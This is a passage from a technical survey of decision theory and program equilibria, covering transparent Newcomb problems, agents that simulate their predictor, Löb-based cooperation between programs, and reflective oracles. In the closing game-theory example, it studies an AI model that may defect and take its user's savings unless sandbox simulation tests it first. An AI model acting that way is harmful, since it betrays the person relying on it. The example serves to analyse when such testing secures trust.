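The last policy is the contrarian again. The third, a conformist, has the opposite problem, because either forecast would come true. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor can control such an agent by choosing which consistent possibility to bring about. But the agent chooses its policy, and if it takes one box whatever it sees, it leaves the predictor only one consistent outcome, in which the agent gets a million.

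The Alignment Forum's entry on Omega discusses a related difficulty in Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying in a desert, and a driver will rescue you only if you promise to pay $100 once you reach town. If the driver is a perfect predictor, someone who would never pay never reaches town. It is unclear what the driver is predicting about that person, since "this person is in town and refuses to pay" is a contradiction.

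### Three repairs

One repair is to keep contrarians out of the game, as orthonormal suggested in 2009. cousin_it objected that this forbids the agent from thinking certain thoughts, although the puzzle is supposed to depend only on its choice. He added that nobody would pass the test, because if Omega can read p from your brain, you can learn something about p by introspection and then act against it. JGWeissman replied that the objection would matter only if Omega ruled out a strategy that would otherwise win. JGWeissman's reply is stronger, because knowing roughly what you will do causes no contradiction unless you then try to do something else.

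A second repair is to predict the agent's response to a stipulated input. The driver asks what you would do if you received the experience of being in town, and your decision procedure has an answer to that even if you never get there. The Alignment Forum entry notes that UDT already works with maps from inputs to outputs, so it doesn't run into the contradiction. With transparent boxes, the predictor can test the response to a full box, as in Drescher's own formulation:

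```
def world():
    prediction = S("full")
    seen = "full" if prediction == "one" else "empty"
    choice = S(seen)
    opaque = 1000000 if seen == "full" else 0
    return opaque if choice == "one" else opaque + 1000
```

This program always finishes if S does. Replacing `S("full")` with `S("empty")` in the second line gives an equally well-defined problem with different payoffs:

| Policy | Predictor tests "full" | Predictor tests "empty" |
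|---|---|---|
| One box either way | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes either way | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Contrarian | $0 | $1,001,000 |

When the predictor tests how the agent responds to a full box, the contrarian ends up in front of an empty box and takes only that. A commenter on *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* argued that this isn't a problem, because the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and that forecast was right. When the predictor tests the response to an empty box, the contrarian is the best policy of the four. The best policy therefore depends on which input the predictor tests, and "the predictor is always right" doesn't specify that input.

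The third repair is to define the predictor on whole policies, by listing whether it fills the box for each of the four. Two entries follow from the story. The predictor fills the box for an agent that one-boxes either way and leaves it empty for one that two-boxes either way. The modeller has to choose the other two entries, but only the contrarian's affects which policy is best. If the predictor fills the box for contrarians, they collect $1,001,000, the highest possible payoff. If it doesn't, one-boxing either way is at least as good as any other policy.

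Under all of these repairs, the forecast no longer has to match what every possible agent actually does. Stipulating the input is usually the most convenient repair, because the modeller can write it as one call to S and say exactly what the predictor is right about.

### A stronger agent that does worse

The agent may also be able to calculate the forecast from the predictor's code. In April 2010 Drescher proposed a problem about this, and cousin_it posted it on LessWrong in 2011 as "Agent simulates predictor". The predictor has little computing power but can prove things about the agent's code. The agent has the predictor's code and enough computing power to run it to the end. The boxes are opaque, as in the ordinary problem. Events then go as follows:

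1. The agent is able to run the predictor and learn the forecast. From then on it treats the contents of the box as fixed.
2. With the contents fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent will take both.
3. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can prove steps 1 and 2 by reasoning about the agent's code in general terms.
4. The predictor therefore forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
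5. The agent runs the predictor, finds that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The forecast is correct. A simpler agent that couldn't run the predictor, and that the predictor could prove to be a one-boxer, would have received $1,000,000. Yudkowsky had described this problem in the 2009 thread. He said that someone who tries to work out what Omega will do "first" only wants to know so that they can take both boxes, and that Omega knows this too. In terms of a Stackelberg game, an agent that computes the forecast becomes the follower instead of the leader.

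Replacing the predictor's code with an action oracle, `oracle()`, hides the problem. The agent then has no code to run, so step 1 can't happen and conditional simulation takes one box as usual. Writing the forecast as `S("boxes")` also hides the problem, because this predictor isn't powerful enough to run S. All three predictors are always right, yet the agent's payoff depends on which program the modeller writes.

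### What the proofs establish

In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, orthonormal proves results for two versions of the problem, using Peano arithmetic (PA) and standard set theory, which is stronger. The agent again looks for proofs of the highest payoff first, and takes both boxes if it finds no proof. Omega looks for a proof of either choice and leaves the box empty if it finds none.

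| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Omega searches | All proofs in PA | Set theory, up to length N |
| Agent searches | Set theory, up to length N | All proofs in PA |
| Opaque box | Full | Empty |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent's search is finite, so PA can prove each step of it and whatever choice it leads to. Set theory proves this in general, and also proves that PA never proves anything false. Set theory therefore proves that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does, and this proof is short enough for the agent to find. The agent can then prove that one-boxing leads to a full box and pays $1,000,000. It can't prove that anything pays more, so it takes one box, and Omega finds the PA proof of this choice and fills the opaque box.

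The second version swaps the two searches. Omega's search is now finite, so PA can prove its result and therefore what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, which is the first payoff it looks for. If the box is empty, the best payoff it can prove is $1,000, again from two-boxing. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. Omega finds a short proof of this in set theory and leaves the box empty.

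*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* removes the limit N and gets the same two results, so time limits are not essential. Instead of a longer search, the deductively stronger side gets extra axioms, namely every true statement of the form "all numbers n have property P", where P is something a program can check for each n. The consistency of PA is one such statement. The idea came from Jessica Taylor. It is enough that one side can settle more questions about programs while the other has a theory that proves the first side's theory sound.

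A commenter on orthonormal's post noted that in the second version, the agent's formal system can't prove that Omega's is consistent. One could argue that two-boxing is then correct, since the agent can't rule out that Omega is reasoning from false premises. The commenter was still worried that PA proves that one-boxing pays $0 and doesn't also prove that it pays $1,000,000. The agent therefore has only an unfavourable account of what one-boxing would do, rather than two conflicting accounts.

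### The limited predictor problem

In a problem closely related to Drescher's, the predictor has time to simulate the agent for only N steps. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes that it will take both boxes. A program that immediately returns "one" gets the million, but an agent that has to work out what to do must finish within N steps to get it.

An agent with a provability oracle can do this easily, because the oracle completes the proof search in a single step. If the agent finishes in fewer than N steps, the oracle confirms that the simulation will be accurate, and the agent takes one box.

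Without an oracle, the agent may be bound to fail. Suppose N is a random number of 1,000 binary digits. No program much shorter than 1,000 bits can specify it, so the predictor's code is at least about that long. Any proof about the world program must include this code, so the proof is at least as long. Searching through all possible proofs of that length takes more than 2^1000 steps, which is more than N, so the agent always finds the proof too late.

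The argument doesn't apply if N is enormous but has a short definition, because an agent can then keep track of its own running time and prove that it will finish before the simulation stops. Suppose the agent's running time is at most 10^(10^L), where L is the length of the longest proof it needs. If N is 10^(10^(10^10)), which takes only one line of code to define, the agent succeeds as long as that proof is shorter than ten billion symbols.

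This agent chooses how long to run as well as what to return, and it makes both of its assumptions true by acting on them. A world program that records only the returned action would omit the running time, which the predictor also responds to.

### Choosing a policy before computing the prediction

Abram Demski gives the most developed answer to Drescher's problem in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, where the agent chooses its policy before it knows the forecast. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses these early probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and uses the policy to turn the later probabilities into an action.

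The first stage has to be short enough for the predictor to work out which policy the agent chose. At that point the agent doesn't know the prediction but can still see that the prediction will match whatever policy it chooses, so it chooses to be a predictable one-boxer. Later it can calculate the prediction exactly, but its policy is still to one-box.

The best policy still depends on how the predictor uses its estimate of the probability that the agent will one-box. If the predictor fills the box whenever that estimate is at least 95 percent, the best policy is to one-box with a probability just above 95 percent, for an expected payoff of about $1,000,050. If it puts in an amount proportional to the estimate, the best policy is to always one-box.

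In a comment on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (Chris_Leong, 2018), jessicata described the same idea as committing early in "logical time", so that even a predictor with little computing power will know the agent's policy.

Demski himself calls the method "just a dirty trick". Someone has to decide how long the first stage lasts. If it is too short, the early beliefs are too crude to rely on, and if it is too long, the agent already knows the forecast and two-boxes. He offers no principle for choosing the length, and his results hold only in the limit, as both stages get longer. He also thinks the method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it as a random experiment. The agent eventually becomes convinced, by an argument based on Löb's theorem, that crossing is bad, and it stops crossing however slowly the first stage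 grows.

Demski and Garrabrant raise a broader difficulty for UDT. Following the policy an earlier self would have chosen makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation, but an agent smaller than its world has to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

Another approach restricts which facts the agent may use. An agent could notice that acting on any long proof leads to $1,000, and act only on a short proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It might still compute the prediction, but it would ignore it. It is difficult to make this behavior follow from the agent's general decision rule. The proof-based agents of 2011 could not reject a valid proof based on the consequences of using it.

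Learning agents often try actions at random to find out what those actions do, but this makes the problem worse. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that gets a small reward for one action and a much bigger reward if a predictor expects it to take the other. If the predictor is no more powerful than the agent, it can't foresee the random trials. The agent then learns from these trials that the first action earns the small reward without losing the big one, and starts choosing it regularly. The predictor learns to expect this, so the agent stops getting the big reward.

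Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, so an agent that experiments with stealing could learn that stealing is worthwhile. But an interviewer who can read the applicant's character won't hire someone whose policy is to steal.

### Is the problem fair?

In the paper that introduced FDT, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. A game that rewards only agents who follow the rule of choosing the alphabetically first option is unfair, and no decision theory should have to win it. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris_Leong asked whether it is still fair when the predictor can predict only agents below a certain level of complexity.

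One reply was that Drescher's problem isn't fair. The person who replied had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: one-player games in tree form, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. The problem doesn't translate into any of them, and nobody had found a suitable class for ordinary programs.

Another reply was that a problem is fair if it captures something in the real world, and that this one captures bargaining. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise they both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. The human expects the agent to predict their number and choose the best response to it, so they write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets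 $1 because the human can't simulate the agent.

The first reply is correct by the FDT paper's definition. Two programs that both return "one" can receive different amounts if the predictor can prove this about only one of them. But that doesn't make the problem as arbitrary as the alphabetical game. A predictor that can't follow complicated reasoning is far more realistic than one that never fails, and an agent might well meet an opponent who exploits its superior foresight.

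A third reply changes the setting to a long series of these problems, in which both sides have enough computing power to work out what happened in all the earlier rounds. A predictor that learns from those rounds will eventually recognise any regular policy, whatever code produces it. The outcome then depends only on the policy, so the problem is fair after all.

### Learning over many rounds

More recent work on repeated problems uses infra-Bayesian agents, which plan for the worst case. The 2026 experiment by Aryal and colleagues kept the prediction hidden, so it doesn't test what happens when the agent sees it. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a more general model, which assigns each policy a set of possible histories, with weights. The weights in a history may add up to less than 1. If a round goes worse for the best policy than it should, its weight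 is below 1, so a long run of such rounds has almost no weight. This makes it possible to prove that the agent's average payoff approaches the best possible one if the problem is "pseudocausal".

A problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy such that any other policy does equally well when it leads only to histories in which the best policy would have taken the same actions. A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes fails this condition.

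When the predictor tests how the agent responds to a full box, the two best policies are always one-boxing and the conformist's policy, and neither has the property. The contrarian sees an empty box and takes only that box, as an agent that always one-boxes would, and gets $0. An agent that always takes both boxes also sees an empty box, acts as the conformist would there, and gets $1,000. Both get less than the best policies entirely because they would take both boxes in front of a full box, which they never see.

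The condition holds when the predictor tests the response to an empty box. The contrarian policy is the best one, and every other policy leads to an action that the contrarian wouldn't have taken. The condition also holds for the full-box test if the predictor occasionally fills or empties the box at random, because the agent can then see either a full or an empty box under every policy.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should be able to learn the full-box version without this noise. Those who excuse the failure argue that a learning agent has to drop a hypothesis once it sees something the hypothesis rules out, so an agent that expects its one-boxing to fill the box has to drop that hypothesis when it sees an empty box.

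## Extending the model to two programs that predict each other

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs, each program can both predict and choose, whereas in Newcomb's problem one side predicts and the other chooses. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the payoffs below, with the row player's first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
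| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each player therefore faces a small Newcomb problem. The other player's cooperation is the opaque box, which holds 3 or nothing, and defecting collects a visible prize of 1. If one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the first player's expected payoff is

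3q + (1 − p).

If q is fixed, the best choice is p = 0. The game's only Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone) is for both players to defect, which gives each of them 1. Cooperating can be better than defecting only if q depends on p, and that is determined by how each program predicts the other.

### Submitting programs instead of actions

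In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts:

```
def game(P1, P2):
    a = P1(P2)      # P1 reads the code of P2
    b = P2(P1)      # P2 reads the code of P1
    return payoff[a, b]
```

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player gains by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in a 2004 paper. Submitting a program is a commitment, as in the Stackelberg reading of Newcomb's problem, but here both players commit at once. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes the game as analogous to Newcomb's problem and was inspired by proposals for solving it.

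Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit Tennenholtz's program. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had both found this program in the 1980s.

The method can support many other outcomes. Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the others did their worst. In this game, that minimum is 1. In Filan's (2026) interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60 percent of the time. Their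 payoffs are 1.8 and 3.4. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would defect if the first submitted any other program.

These equilibria are fragile because they depend on identical text. One extra space in one program turns mutual cooperation into mutual defection. Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula in recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and he thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway. A better program would predict what the opponent does and respond to that.

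### Simulating the opponent

The obvious method is to run the opponent and copy its action:

```
def copycat(opponent):
    return opponent(copycat)
```

`copycat` is the simulating predictor again, with cooperation in place of filling the box. It works well if only one player uses it, because an opponent who knows this does best to submit a program that cooperates. But if both players submit `copycat`, each call starts another and neither program ever returns an action.

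Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs this with one extra step. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and simulates the opponent only if it doesn't:

```
def grounded(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return opponent(grounded)
```

When two such programs meet, each call has probability ε of ending the chain. The innermost program cooperates, the one that called it does the same, and so on up to the top, so both always cooperate. The expected number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 0.05 this is 19, and the chance of needing 100 or more is about 0.6 percent.

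Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. For the program, the rounds are levels of simulation, and the game is played only once.

To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent of `grounded` cooperates with probability p. The simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability p. `grounded` therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent expects

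3 × [ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

This increases with p if ε is below 2/3, so the best reply is to cooperate. At exactly 2/3 the opponent is indifferent. Two `grounded` programs thus form an equilibrium for any ε from 0 to 2/3, and the two players can use different values. At least one value must be above 0, or the programs never finish.

A small ε limits how much `grounded` loses against a program that always defects. With ε = 0.05, the opponent gets 1.15 and `grounded` gets 0.95, compared with 1 each if both defect. But a small ε also requires more computation, nearly all of it repetitive. Oesterheld suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the depth at random instead of making the calls.

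### How far simulation can go

If a program has to simulate two opponents and simulates each with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For ε below 1/2 this is more than one, so the number of simulations tends to grow and the programs may never finish.

Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids the explosion but can lose necessary information. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example with three players. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 alone defects, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 takes 3 from it. Player 2 ends up with less than 6 only if player 3 defects as well and player 1 takes 3 from player 2, which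 leaves it with 5. So player 1 needs to know who defected first. If it simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the entries before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, at each earlier stage, removing entries from the start of the sequence before passing it on. The simulated programs have fewer stages left, so the process ends. Each program also receives a full history of play, which shows who defected first.

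Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for players whose programs share a random sequence. It is almost as broad as Tennenholtz's, the main restriction being that each player must get strictly more than the minimum they could secure. The shared sequence also lets players correlate their actions, which makes some further payoffs possible.

Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot produce all of Tennenholtz's equilibria, and which ones they can produce is an open question. But Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma above and the three-player example are both games of this kind. The modeller's assumption about random numbers, which already affected the one-player problem, helps determine which equilibria exist here.

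### Proving that the opponent cooperates

A program can also predict its opponent by proof. FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev first analysed, cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with it:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent(fairbot) == 'C'"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because PA would then have proved something false. Less obviously, two FairBots cooperate with each other. This could appear to cause the same endless loop as with `copycat`, since each FairBot seems to need a proof about the other's search, and that search is for a proof about its own.

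Löb's theorem prevents the loop. Let A stand for "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B for "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and let □ again mean "PA proves". Barasz and colleagues reason as follows:

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves that FairBot 1 does, so PA proves □A → B. In the same way, PA proves □B → A.
2. Together these give: if □A and □B, then A and B.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
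4. Steps 2 and 3 give: □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs return "C". The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. They can be written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different formal systems.

As written, FairBot needs a provability oracle, because no ordinary program can search all possible proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to length k. Two such FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough for the proof, even if the limits differ. If the limits are too small, both programs find no proof and defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since formalised this bounded theory, including the cooperation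 result, in the proof-checking language Lean (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

### The statement the program tries to prove

The argument for FairBot does not use the payoffs. If a program searches for a proof that its opponent defects, and defects when it finds one, the same five steps show that two copies of it defect against each other. Oesterheld points out in the interview that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels, and that the programmer has to make the program search for a proof of the good outcome. Löb's theorem could lead a badly designed agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it helps the players here only because FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates.

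Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when the two kinds of program meet. One program defects unless it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and the other cooperates unless it finds a proof that the first defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. It also turns any proof into another of the same length, if the formal system treats the two labels alike. So either both searches succeed or both fail.

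If both searches succeeded, the program that looks for a proof of defection would defect. But its opponent would have proved that it cooperates, and a sound system cannot prove a false statement. Both searches therefore fail, and each program falls back on its default. The one that defects by default gets 4 and the one that cooperates by default gets 0. This holds for every limit on proof length.

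Another program cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", which is weaker than "the opponent cooperates" and so easier to prove. When this program plays a copy of itself, both halves of the statement are the same, so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem. The proof-based agent in Newcomb's problem uses statements of the same form.

These programs also cooperate with programs that predict by simulation, so players can cooperate even if they choose different methods of prediction. When FairBot plays `grounded`, PA can prove that `grounded` cooperates if FairBot does, because `grounded` either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. FairBot in turn cooperates if PA proves that `grounded` does. PA can therefore prove that `grounded` cooperates if PA proves that it does. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that `grounded` cooperates, so both programs cooperate.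 Oesterheld notes that playing against `grounded` is like playing against a copy of oneself.

### Cooperating with a program that can't respond

FairBot and `grounded` both cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that ignores its input and always cooperates. They each get 3, although defecting would yield 4. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, think this is a serious fault. In their example, you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, which might infect your friends. The virus could mutate and make you much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. This can be modelled as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would infect their friends to reward the virus for not mutating.

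An alternative program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests. The opponent must provably cooperate with PrudentBot and provably defect against a program that always defects. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, fails the second test. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, as long as the proof search for the second test uses a stronger system than PA. Proving that FairBot defects against a defector requires showing that PA doesn't prove the defector cooperates. This requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove about itself.

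`grounded` cooperates with probability ε even against a defector, so PrudentBot cooperates with it only if PrudentBot's test is loosened. If the test requires only a proof that the opponent defects against a defector with probability at least θ, the two programs cooperate whenever θ is no higher than 1 − ε.

In the interview, Oesterheld is less sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake. A player might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot. An opponent that appears to be facing CooperateBot could then be in a simulation run by the second program, which won't cooperate with it if it defects. This is the simulation argument for one-boxing, applied to a game between programs. It applies when the other player is someone who might submit such a test, but it hardly applies when the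 other player is a cold virus.

### Reflective oracles

An action oracle is hard to extend to two players. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each program knew the other's choice before making its own, no pair of choices would be consistent, because the loser would always want to switch. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions only about programs that don't call an oracle, and both players call one.

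Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that answers questions about programs that may call the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability r. The oracle O follows two rules:

- if M returns 1 with probability greater than r, then O(M, r) = 1
- if M returns 1 with probability less than r, then O(M, r) = 0

If the probability is exactly r, the oracle may give either answer or randomise between them. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

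The contrarian of the one-player problem now has a consistent prediction. Let M ask whether it returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer:

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2).

Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability x, so M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the rules would require x = 1, but then M would never return 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, they would require x = 0, but then M would always return 1. The only consistent value is therefore x = 1/2, where M returns 1 exactly half the time and the rules allow the oracle to randomise. A predictor that outputs a probability can't be right about every program, but a reflective oracle outputs only a yes or no, and its randomness makes the program's output random.

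### Why best responses lead to defection

A CDT agent can use this oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. First, rescale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Let u(1) and u(0) be the utilities it gets when the world program runs with its own action replaced by 1 or 0 and everything else unchanged. Define a program E that returns 1 with probability

[u(1) − u(0) + 1] / 2.

The program E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2 and acts on the answer. The other player's program can do the same, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even though each program is predicting the other.

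Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. An agent takes an action for certain if that action is better, and may randomise only if the two are equally good. Each player's strategy is therefore a best response to the others', which is what a Nash equilibrium requires. In matching pennies, for example, both players choose heads half the time. In games with several equilibria, different reflective oracles lead to different ones, so specifying only that the oracle is reflective doesn't determine the outcome.

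In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. We can check this by dividing the payoffs by 4 and letting action 1 be cooperation. Whatever the opponent does, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1/4, so E returns 1 with probability (−1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/8. The oracle must therefore answer 0, and the agent defects. Two such agents get 1 each (before scaling), even though each can get perfectly accurate answers about the other.

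An agent built the same way takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only when the oracle reports that the agent one-boxes with probability greater than 1/2. A CDT agent holds the oracle's answer fixed when it compares its actions, so one-boxing looks $1,000 worse than two-boxing. The oracle correctly reports that the agent will take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

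The result changes if the agent also varies the oracle's answer, as cousin_it's conditional simulation did in 2009. The table applies the formula for E to both problems. Action 1 is one-boxing or cooperating, and the largest payoff is rescaled to 1.

| Problem | What changes with the agent's action | Chance that E returns 1 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Only the choice of boxes | 0.4995 | Both boxes |
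| Newcomb's problem | The choice and the forecast | 0.9990 | One box |
| Dilemma against a copy | Only the agent's own move | 0.375 | Defect |
| Dilemma against a copy | Both moves | 0.75 | Cooperate |

So neither one-boxing nor cooperation follows from having an oracle, even one that is always right. The agent must also treat the oracle's answer as changing with its own action. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has a reason to do so because the forecast is explicitly about its own program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent has to know that the other program is a copy of itself, or find some other connection between their actions. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't supply that knowledge.

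### Copying through an oracle

Programs that copy their opponents instead of best-responding to them can cooperate through a reflective oracle. Two copycats no longer loop forever, since each can ask the oracle about the other. But their only constraint is p = q, so they may both cooperate, both defect or randomise with any equal probabilities, depending on the oracle. Adding Oesterheld's ε removes this freedom. The conditions become

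p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p,

and the only solution is p = q = 1.

How the program is generous also matters. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes NicerBot, which cooperates with probability ε more than it expects from its opponent. Two NicerBots cooperate fully, but NicerBot isn't a best response to itself, because a program that cooperates with it with probability 1 − ε still receives full cooperation and gets 3 + ε instead of 3. `grounded` would respond to the same drop by cooperating slightly less, so for ε below 2/3 the drop wouldn't benefit the program.

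*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* also observes that replacing proofs with probabilistic predictions solved some problems with Löb's theorem but lost the cooperation the theorem had provided.

### Approximating a reflective oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show that one can be limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's behaviour. In general, though, nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

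Wyeth and colleagues use it to solve a problem about players who learn. A Bayesian player can learn to predict its opponents only if its initial beliefs give some probability to what they actually do. But the opponents are also learning about the player, so its beliefs must cover strategies that depend on beliefs like its own. Earlier researchers had found only small classes of strategies that satisfied this condition for every player. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that contains all computable strategies as well as the best responses to beliefs about the class.

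In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with such beliefs approach an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. If they don't know the game, they can reach a similar result by repeatedly drawing a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and acting on it for a while. They must all use the same reflective oracle, which is a strong assumption about players who are otherwise strangers.

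This work brings the oracle closer to real computation, but best-responding agents still defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A repeated dilemma has cooperative equilibria because players can punish a defection later. These equilibria don't require players to read each other's code.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents instead predict whole universes that may contain agents using the same predictor. The paper proves that a suitable oracle exists. Since each agent is part of what it predicts, an agent that chose by conditioning on its action, as in EDT, could treat that action as evidence about what similar agents do. This would provide the connection that the CDT agents lack.

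### Paying to simulate

So far, predicting has not reduced any program's payoff. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer let one player accept a lower payoff to learn the other's action before choosing. Simulation is then an optional move in the game.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which they split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice can pay $7,000 to test the AI in a sandbox, and will then trust it only if it cooperates. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

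| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has its own interests. Alice's trust is the full box, and defecting is like taking both boxes. Without simulation, Bobble is so likely to defect in every equilibrium that Alice walks out. Adding simulation creates another equilibrium, in which both sides randomise:

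- Alice must be indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly. Simulation saves her 100 if Bobble defects and costs 7, so Bobble defects with probability 7/100.
- Bobble must be indifferent between its actions. Cooperating always pays 25, and defecting pays 150 if Alice trusts blindly. She therefore does so with probability 25/150 = 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6.

Alice's expected payoff is 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. There is still an equilibrium in which she walks out and both get nothing.

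If simulation costs only $1,000, Alice still simulates five-sixths of the time, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Bobble's defection rate falls to 1 percent, and Alice's expected gain rises to $23,750.

Being able to simulate can also hurt the simulator. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give this example, where the row player may simulate the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
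| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the row player answers with Down, and the row player gets 2 and the column player 1. But if the row player is sure to simulate the column player and respond, the column player chooses Right, and the row player gets 1 and the column player 2. Simulating makes the row player the follower, like the agent in Drescher's problem.

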